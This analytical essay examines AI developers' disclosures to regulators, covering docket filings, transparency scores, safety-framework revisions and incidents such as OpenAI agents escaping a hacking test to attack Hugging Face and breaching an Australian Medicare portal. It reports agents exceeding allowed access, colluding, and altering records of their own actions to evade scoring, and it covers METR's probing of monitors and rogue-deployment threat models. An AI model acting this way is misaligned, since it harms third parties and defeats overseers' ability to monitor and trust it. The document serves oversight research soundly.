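Anthropic's filing was much less informative about how to assess a particular system. Anthropic left out Section 3, which asked how developers could find weaknesses, how they could detect incidents after release, and what information they should give to the companies that build on their models. Two of the section's four questions were priorities. Anthropic may have skipped it because, as it argued under question 5(b), the field lacks good ways to measure security. Elsewhere it mentioned two of its published studies of whether models can sabotage work and whether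 monitors notice. It described the results as "meaningful but incomplete coverage" and gave no detection rates.

Questions 1(b) and 2(b) asked, among other things, how threats and protections differ between internal and external deployment. Neither question was a priority, and neither has a heading in Anthropic's filing. The filing discusses the company's own use of agents to show that they make staff more productive. It cites research reporting gains of roughly two to three times compared with a year earlier, and describes lawyers writing evaluation scripts and designers producing code. An official reading it would learn that Anthropic relied heavily on agents internally, but not what access the agents had or what had gone wrong.

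Even where Anthropic's filing gave a question a heading, the answer was sometimes partial. Question 4(e) asked whether agents were widely deployed on the open internet and how anyone could track the volume of their traffic. Anthropic's heading repeated only the first half. The filing answered that agents increasingly browse the web as people do, then argued that identity standards should not let intermediaries block agents or charge them fees. Such standards might help websites count agents, but the filing did not propose a way to track traffic or give any figures for it. Question 4(c) listed five kinds of counterparty an agent might deal with. The answer focused on connected software and services and did not discuss machinery or people who are not using the agent.

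### Was this selective response?

Anthropic answered four of the nine priority questions and seven of the fifteen others. Picking 11 questions at random would also include about four priority questions on average, so the center's priorities do not seem to have guided the choice. Three of the seven non-priority answers were about what the government and researchers should do next, and Anthropic used them to recommend industry-led standards, better measurement and few technical mandates. This pattern is suggestive, but a single filing can't establish a motive.

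Skipping the whole section on assessment is also weaker evidence than it seems. Someone choosing questions at random would skip all four in that section about 7% of the time, and would skip at least one of the five sections entirely almost 20% of the time. Companies do not choose at random, because the person who can answer one question in a section can often answer the rest. An absent specialist or a tight deadline could therefore also leave the whole section blank.

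OpenAI seems to have chosen differently. Wallsten and Oh Lam list it as addressing 12 questions, including all nine priorities. If that is right, a frontier developer could answer the questions on assessment that Anthropic left out. But their index may have errors in its OpenAI entry, since its Anthropic entry is incomplete. For Anthropic, it lists only the six lettered questions that the filing mentions in its cross-references and misses five others that have their own headings.

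The index does not list OpenAI under 1(b) or 2(b) either. It lists at least eleven other filers under 1(b), including Perplexity and Palantir, so it was possible to answer the question. Many of them risked less by answering, since they do not train frontier models and could discuss internal deployment without describing an unreleased model. The index does not show how well they addressed the question.

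The industry's joint letter was the least specific. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) is three pages long and does not number the questions it answers, although the center had asked respondents to do so. It describes four dangers and recommends five areas for research and guidance. It acknowledges that prompt injection, a serious weakness in which instructions hidden in a web page or document take over an agent, is "currently unsolved".

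Such an admission does little harm to any one developer, because it applies to all of them. The rate of successful attacks on each member's latest agent would have been far more useful to the center, and more awkward for the company with the highest rate. An association has to write something that all its members can accept, so its letters will usually leave out the differences between them. An agency that wants to know about those differences has to ask the companies individually.

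### No new facts about capability

Neither filing contains a test score for an unreleased model, a failure rate the developers had not already published, or an account of an internal incident. Anthropic's most precise figure, that its model Claude asks for clarification on 16.4% of turns in the most complex tasks, comes from research the company had already published. So do its figures on productivity and on how often experienced users let an agent act without approval. Its figure of roughly one thousand subscribers who first tried its browser agent describes a product launch.

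Anthropic also wrote that its list of threats came from its research and red-teaming "rather than observed incidents". This describes only the source of the list, though an official might take it to mean that there had been no real attacks. The obvious next question is whether the company had observed any such incidents, including in internal use, but officials have no routine way to ask it through a docket.

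The design of the request explains much of this silence. NIST said it would post relevant comments without redaction and warned people not to include confidential business information. A developer that followed this advice would leave out most of the information that only it had. The center also said it did not want comments on the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks, so the lack of hacking scores is not a sign of evasion. Replies were voluntary, so developers could skip questions without breaking any rule.

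The center was learning more through its testing agreements. Anthropic said the testing had "materially improved what we ship" but did not say what the testers had found. According to NIST, the center has completed more than 40 evaluations under agreements with developers, some on advanced models that remain unreleased. A company that says little in a public docket may therefore still tell the same officials a great deal in private.

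This makes a thin public reply hard for outsiders to interpret. Officials can compare it with what they already know, but a researcher reading the docket can't tell whether a developer has withheld a fact from the government or only from the public. The theory that silence implies bad news is little help when the silence has such an obvious innocent explanation.

### How an agency could ask better

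An agency could make gaps easier to see by asking for a short table with every reply. For each question, the respondent would mark whether it answered fully, answered in part, had no relevant information, or had information it would share only in confidence. The last option would tell the agency where to follow up with a private meeting or a binding order. A company could still mark "no relevant information" falsely, but that would be a specific statement that a later inspection or leak could disprove.

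Agencies could also ask more concrete questions. The center asked what methods "could be used" to find weaknesses, which invites general advice. It might have asked which methods the respondent had used in the past six months, on which released products, and how often those methods had revealed a serious problem. Many companies would decline to answer in public, but their refusals would be easier to compare than general statements about good practice.

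An agency that takes comments privately might get franker answers but less outside scrutiny. NIST (2026) collected comments by email on its draft guidance on benchmark tests and said it did not plan to publish them, although disclosure laws might apply to them. Rivals and academics can't correct a misleading comment they haven't seen, and nobody outside the agency can tell who took part. An agency could reduce these problems by publishing a list of respondents and a summary of each reply, with confidential details removed.

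NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring uplift, meaning how much an AI system improves what its users can do. Developers have run many uplift tests and know which ones give misleading results. The center could use the comment period to ask each developer whether it already follows each of the draft's main recommendations, then compare the replies with its own records from testing that developer's models.

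## What AI developers disclose, and what came out late

Developers publish far more about their models in their own documents than in replies to public dockets. A new model usually comes with a system card, which describes its tests and safeguards. The largest developers also publish safety frameworks, which explain how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. Researchers who score these documents can identify the subjects that companies avoid. Incident records show how long a company knew about a problem before it told anyone, which the scores can't show.

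### Scores for openness

For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each a type of information a company could publish about its main model. They asked the companies to submit reports and gathered the information themselves for six, including Anthropic. The index measures whether a company has disclosed something, not whether the disclosure is true.

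The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41, close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Changes in method may explain part of the fall, since the researchers rewrote many indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. But established companies also lost points. Meta fell by 29, OpenAI by 14, Google by 6 and Anthropic by 5. Some companies stopped publishing facts they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, for example, gave figures for its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

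Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, how people use their models, and the models' effects. They more readily published test results, but often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A regulator would need to know this because a model trained on the answers can score well without having the ability being tested.

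The earlier rise in scores suggests that an agency can learn more by asking companies directly. When the researchers first requested reports in 2024, companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher in 2025. A company can therefore score low because it made little effort to answer or because it had something to hide.

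In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies' safety practices, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The top three companies received higher grades for sharing information, with a B+ for Anthropic and a B- for the other two.

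The experts could grade developers only on the information available to them, and the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. Anthropic had not yet disclosed that some of its biological-weapon filters had been off for eleven months. OpenAI received the highest grade for risk assessment, and about two weeks after the cut-off one of its agents broke into an Australian government website.

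Even when companies publish results on the same subject, outsiders may be unable to compare them. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) examined what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI disclose about whether a monitor can detect misbehavior by reading a model's written reasoning. All three publish results, but Anthropic defines some measures differently. The paper recommends that evaluators with access to more than public documents repeat the comparison.

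### Commitments that change quietly

No one seems to have fully scored yet how well developers meet their duties under California's SB 53, and their quarterly summaries of internal risk are confidential. The closest study, *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), compared successive versions of the safety frameworks that the law requires developers to publish. It also checked whether readers could learn what had changed from each developer's own account of a revision.

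Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers. Eight of the revisions came with an explanation or a list of changes. These eight contained 392 changes that mattered to what the developer had promised, and the developers' accounts left out the details of nearly two-thirds of them. The accounts did not mention 30% of the changes at all, and for another 34% they gave the general subject but not the specific change or its direction.

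Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Developers left 70% of these changes unclear or unmentioned, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold partly by AI research progressing at twice its 2020–2024 pace. It replaced this with a vaguer comparison to "historical rates" while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version replaced this promise with an optional clause on third-party evaluation, which OpenAI did not mention in its twelve-item list of changes.

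SB 53 requires a developer to publish a materially changed framework and justify the change within 30 days. The rate of unclear or unmentioned changes was 60% in the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% in the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to measure the law's effect. A developer can still justify a new framework without listing every promise it has dropped, and Zhu proposes requiring such a list. A marked-up copy of the old text would also show what was dropped. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest.

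The exact percentages are less certain than the examples, which anyone can check against the published texts. Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models to help classify the changes and check the results, and no other person classified them independently. The models often disagreed about whether an account was specific enough to count as an announcement, though using different Claude models changed the results by only a few percentage points. Zhu does not claim that developers intended to hide the changes. The people who write the announcements may be more enthusiastic about new promises than abandoned ones.

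### What is missing about internal models

SB 53 and Europe's code of practice both require developers to report something about the models they use internally, but neither specifies which facts. Charnock and colleagues suggest starting with four questions that they think would be useful without burdening companies too much:

- Which worrying behaviors does the developer monitor, and how will it respond to them?
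- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?

Companies have published some information about their internal AI systems. OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents. Anthropic has disclosed that it tested Claude Mythos Preview for misaligned behavior for 24 hours before allowing wide internal use. In August, it described an unreleased system called Model 2, which it has no plans to sell. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Model 2 scores about 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index but has not been through the full set of pre-release tests.

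Human review is harder to assess from public documents. Anthropic says Claude writes a large majority of the code added to its production systems, but this doesn't show how much of that code a person reads. Outsiders also can't tell whether the company treats changes to a training run more carefully than changes to a website.

Companies usually publish system cards when they release a model, so a card may leave out internal work that didn't contribute to that model. Charnock and colleagues recommend a separate report at least every 90 days, and sooner if internal use changes significantly. OpenAI's incidents in the summer of 2026 support this advice. An internal-only model entered the Australian website, and an unreleased prototype led the attack on Hugging Face. A company would not normally have published a system card for either model at that stage.

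Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may not be able to verify such reports, but they think developers have little incentive to mislead because a written record could later prove them wrong. They also say pressure to disclose may discourage a company from examining its own practices closely. Both effects depend on developers expecting the truth to come out.

### How long each side knew

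Incident records can show how long a developer was unaware of a problem and how long it then knew about it without disclosing it. A law that requires reports can shorten only the second period.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When an authority knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biological-weapon filters off for contractors | May 2025 to April 2026 | Apparently by April 2026 | No date reported | 14 August 2026 |
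| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | 19 June 2026, Australian time | By 12 August | Email on 10 September, read the next day | 23 September |
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face's systems | 8–13 July 2026 | 20 July | Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized its role | Attack on 16 July, OpenAI's role on 21 July |

OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack when the models escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover that its own models were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

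OpenAI discovered the attack a week after it ended and told the public within about a day. It later acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. If a regulator had sent a binding order on 15 July asking whether any OpenAI agent had attacked another company, OpenAI could sincerely have answered no. An inspector with access to the test logs might have found the attack, but only by noticing evidence that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to bring to its researchers' attention.

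Forlini notes that OpenAI's later 37-page report omitted the instructions the company had given the agents and included no code, while Hugging Face's shorter account contained code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI may have left some of this out for security reasons, but the instructions would have helped outsiders judge whether the company had contributed to the agents' behavior.

### The Medicare email

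The Australian breach took much longer to come out. The agent was researching medical spending and, after failing to get non-public data from another government body, turned to a Medicare statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance system. OpenAI told Services Australia by email that the agent had read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

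Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from government emails and text messages. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching through billions of past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September. It took up to 54 days to find the breach and then at least 29 more to tell the agency. If a 15-day deadline like California's had covered this kind of incident, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before the email.

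According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The blog also cites a Guardian report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's acting prime minister earlier in September and did not mention the breach. Altman may not have known about it, but the meeting shows that officials may not hear about an incident even when they have direct contact with senior executives.

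The government caused some of the delay too. OpenAI had emailed a public tip inbox that Services Australia checked once a day. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the government announced it first.

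OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologized for the access to government websites and for the company's response. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said afterwards that OpenAI had been constructive and open since the breach became public, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). Outsiders have detailed knowledge of the internal dates because a senator requested the government's records and a minister released almost 100 pages of them in November. Without those records, it would be much harder to tell how much of the delay was due to OpenAI and how much to the government.

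### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had screened these workers, but often not carefully enough to exclude even the less capable attackers that Anthropic's safeguards were meant to stop.

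A setting intended only for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging, so Anthropic's reviewers received no alerts from this traffic. An inspector who examined only the alerts would have seen nothing wrong, but one who asked for the number of alerts from each platform might have noticed that the contractors' platforms had produced none for months.

Anthropic later used one of its models to search the contractors' side of every conversation. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own staff. Most of the others came from deliberate safety tests. Employees read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the safety tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations covered information with both harmless and dangerous uses. This is reassuring about what happened, provided the search didn't miss much, but less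 so about Anthropic's controls. The company concluded that other, similar problems were now more likely to exist.

In February 2026, while the filters were still off, Anthropic published a report that rated the risk as very low. The report did not cover the contractor platforms. In August the company raised its rating for that period from very low to low. A law requiring the February report would probably have produced the same mistake, because Anthropic did not know about the gap. After learning of it, the company took about four months to tell the public.

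### Why California received no report about Hugging Face

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) attributes this to the law's narrow definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks from a model's behavior outside an evaluation. No one has reported that the breach caused death, injury or harm on the scale the law calls catastrophic.

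The closest match was the law's category for models that deceive their developer. According to Forlini, the agents altered records of their own actions to keep the automatic scoring system from detecting their cheating. The law's exception for tests designed to provoke deception might not apply, since this test was meant to measure hacking. But OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether the behavior showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

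The Medicare breach would probably not have qualified either, because it injured nobody and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI. The missing filters were a failed safeguard rather than a harmful act by a model, so they also seem to fall outside the definition. All three cases could have helped a regulator understand how well developers control their systems. Scott Singer and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One way would be to require a report whenever a model enters someone else's system without permission, even if nobody is hurt.

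### What companies volunteered

Developers disclosed some problems themselves, so these delays don't show that they hide everything they can. Services Australia learned of the breach from OpenAI, which had searched for similar cases after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic disclosed a gap that outsiders would have struggled to find. It also reported that a few contractors had used a stolen access key to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Anthropic learned of this second problem from an outsider's tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

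OpenAI then began publishing cases under a new disclosure process, starting with six on 16 September (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In one of them, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Four more cases, involving financial, medical and government data, followed a month later and brought the total to 19, most of them from May or June. OpenAI rated two of the new cases "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

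Developers have also given the US government sensitive information that they did not publish. Anthropic and OpenAI told the government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the methods that keep data and communications secure. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

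This supports the view that companies will share some dangerous facts privately when publishing them would help attackers. But a cryptographic discovery also demonstrates a model's ability, whereas a missing filter exposes a mistake by the company, so a company that discloses the first may not disclose the second. Even here, disclosure may have had a drawback for the companies. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both to pause their cryptography research, though the joint statement announced no pause.

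Voluntary disclosure also lets the company decide what to withhold. Before publishing its August report, Anthropic had Mythos 5 compare the draft with internal messages and documents. The model's review called the section it examined largely faithful, but criticized the removal of all details of an incident that was unusually informative about the behavior of Anthropic's models. Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair, but readers still don't know what happened. A review by the company's own product is weak evidence that the rest of the report was complete.

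### Why a candid company can look worse

The public can count only the incidents that someone detected and disclosed:

published incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share of detected incidents published.

Suppose one company monitors its agents carefully and publishes most of what it finds, while another does neither. These invented figures show how misleading a simple count could be:

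| | Candid company | Silent company |
|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 20 | 60 |
| Share detected | 80% | 30% |
| Share of detected incidents published | 90% | 20% |
| Published incidents | About 14 | About 4 |

The silent company has three times as many incidents but appears to have fewer than a third as many. So OpenAI's 19 published cases can't show that its agents behave worse than those of a company that has published none. The concentration of cases in May and June might also partly reflect which records OpenAI searched. *Silent Updates* (2026), which scores disclosures about changes to models after release, includes a similar warning that a low score is not evidence of misconduct.

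Other developers have had incidents too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a May 2026 report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and non-public information, and METR documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. That total also depends on what the companies let METR see, so it doesn't show how often such cases occur across the industry.

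Anthropic said it had disclosed the missing filters partly so that other developers would check for similar gaps. A regulator could make the counts more comparable by ordering every developer to search for the same problem over the same period. For example, it could require each one to list every group of users whose traffic had bypassed its biological-weapon filters since a certain date, and to describe how it had searched, even if it found nothing. Officials could then repeat part of the search.

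Officials could also compare a company's reports with incidents that victims, employees or outside researchers discovered independently. Suppose these sources found ten incidents, four of which the company had already reported. If the company reported about 40% of all incidents, 20 reports would imply about 50 incidents. The true number could be higher, because the company and the other sources are all more likely to notice conspicuous incidents. In the Medicare case, the agency whose website the AI agent entered apparently did not notice until OpenAI wrote to it.

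## Case reports of outside evaluators inside AI companies

Most of the failures at OpenAI and Anthropic became public because the companies found them and chose to announce them. An evaluator working inside a company might find such a problem first, or at least write its own account of it. Frontier developers began to allow this in 2026, mostly by inviting METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), the nonprofit that counted the 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions. Unlike American nuclear and bank inspectors, METR's staff had no legal right to enter, so what they could examine and publish depended on the terms they had negotiated with each company.

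### Three weeks with Anthropic's monitors

According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the first assessment of a developer's internal systems took place in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past the automated systems that watch Anthropic's internal agents. An Anthropic employee had started the collaboration, which covered only some of the company's monitoring and security systems. Anthropic gave the evaluator substantial access to these systems and made staff available to answer questions.

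The evaluator found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about, and the company later fixed some of them. METR did not think any of them severely undermined Anthropic's major safety claims. An information order or mandatory report could not have revealed these weaknesses, because a company can't report what it hasn't discovered. But one person testing part of a system for three weeks can't determine how many weaknesses remain.

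### Four companies that could leave quietly

The 44 cases come from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, based on an exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited written reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI in its own work. METR examined whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but that they could not have protected it well against the company's security and monitoring.

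METR assessed companies rather than products, so it could include models that would never be released to customers. It first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it, although some of METR's earlier agreements had required company approval.

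Until a participating company approved the release of any non-public information, it could withdraw for any reason without the public learning that it had taken part. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left after seeing its results. The theory that a firm reveals bad news by staying silent works only if people know which firms are silent. An agency reading the report would not know whether xAI, for example, had declined, withdrawn or never been invited.

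Companies could also remove or anonymize non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. The companies probably shared more under these terms than they would have otherwise. But the terms also make the report weak evidence about the industry as a whole, since any company with especially embarrassing results could have dropped out.

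### Six days at OpenAI

The outside investigation of the attack on Hugging Face began on 29 July, sixteen days after the attack ended. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They had planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August to fill gaps in their evidence. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated with one another, that about 700 of them had joined the attack, and that some had altered records of their own actions.

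OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had received and whether they had tried to conceal what they did. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the agents' behavior. The evidence suggests that it had, because many of its tasks were unintentionally impossible, which gave the agents a reason to look for ways to cheat.

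OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation would cover, 26 June to 13 July. Related activity had begun during training in May and continued in OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the investigators had agreed not to cover either. They had also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the company's plans to prevent another one, which are the subjects a regulator would probably care about most. Even good answers to all seven questions could leave an agency unable to judge whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

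The investigators could check whether OpenAI had given them everything within the agreed scope. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. It had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI provided a larger one, and they reviewed about 1,300 transcripts in all. They then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript that had produced each. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages, although most transcripts had small gaps.

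This is one of the few direct tests for selective response in these cases. If transcripts had been missing for 3% of the messages, a sample of 100 messages would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one without a transcript. But the messages also came from OpenAI, so the test could not have revealed a gap in both sets of records.

The investigators could not query the main model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the attack and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also had no direct access to data in OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request it from the company, but they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

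The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. Some of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that the model had misrepresented some of the evidence. A different developer's model could have checked the results, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system process its transcripts.

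OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. Those details could have helped outsiders understand why the agents behaved as they did. METR says the company redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

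The public report still described the agents' instructions, which OpenAI's own 37-page account left out. According to METR, OpenAI had told the agents to attack each target only through one specified weakness and warned that they would fail if they used any other method. This evidence favors OpenAI because it indicates that the company's instructions did not encourage the attack.

### What Anthropic left out of its public risk reports

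METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports after reading versions that the public can't see. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might carry out sabotage. METR assessed both the report's argument and its redactions, including how much Anthropic had removed and whether its public reasons were convincing. This gave readers an outsider's view of the decision to withhold passages they couldn't see.

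Outside reviews can change what a company publishes. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of AI automating research. METR published its original review along with an updated one, in which it anticipated changes to Anthropic's report.

On 20 October, METR published a review of another part of Anthropic's August report, on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm.

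Anthropic had withheld some examples from the public version, and those examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for withholding them, but anyone who relied on the public version would have been too optimistic about the monitoring, and only someone who had read both versions could have told them so.

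Two days later, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities. METR had now tested the monitors at two companies and found previously unknown weaknesses at both. An agency should probably expect similar weaknesses at developers that no outsider has tested.

A fourth review compared Anthropic's public and private statements about how much AI was speeding up its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of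 the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The public wording was consistent with that calculation, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader could just as easily have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.3, and only someone with access to the private report could have corrected that impression. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

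### Eleven weeks of evidence, mostly redacted

METR wrote that review as part of its longest engagement, an assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, together doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing used for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free access to Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyze the data.

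METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement, based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, gave 1.9. When METR included other developers' models, the result fell to 1.4. This could be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because the company tunes its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do. METR guessed, also with great uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

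Readers have to choose among these figures without most of the best evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could accelerate other AI developers. This is believable because evidence of how a laboratory sped up its research may also show competitors how to do it. But Anthropic could give the same reason for withholding facts that made it look reckless, so outsiders can't tell from the reason alone what kind of facts are missing.

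The terms were still better for readers than those of the four-company report, which did not mention some removals. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR could also freely state its main conclusions about risk, even if Anthropic redacted the evidence for them.

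### Promises of permanent access

By then Anthropic had agreed to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that every frontier developer do this, and committed Anthropic to it whether or not others followed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised employee-like access too, while Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, also pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

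On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work under the new arrangement and would publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Anthropic is also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture.

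Anthropic wants to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It also says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. But Anthropic chooses its evaluators, and no law prevents it from ending the arrangement.

### Whether these evaluators are independent

METR has been unusually open about how its reliance on AI companies affects its work. It wrote in the four-company report that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies", and that this influenced the exercise's design and smaller decisions. Partly for this reason, it offered silent exit and objected to relatively few kinds of redaction. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although an agency would need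 them to decide which developer to inspect first.

The Hugging Face investigators had a similar worry. METR wrote that they were aware that "we might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future incidents, and that this affected their decisions during drafting and redaction. METR stands by the conclusions of both reports, but a reader who commented on its summary of the four-company report was less reassured, writing that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

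Gyges (2026) answers the question in the title *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with "No", arguing that METR is not meaningfully independent, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works from a research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties this close would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

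Gyges is right about both staff and authority. Large national banks in the United States have an average of 36 federal examiners each, compared with METR's six people at Anthropic. A developer can also let an agreement with METR lapse after an unwelcome report, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

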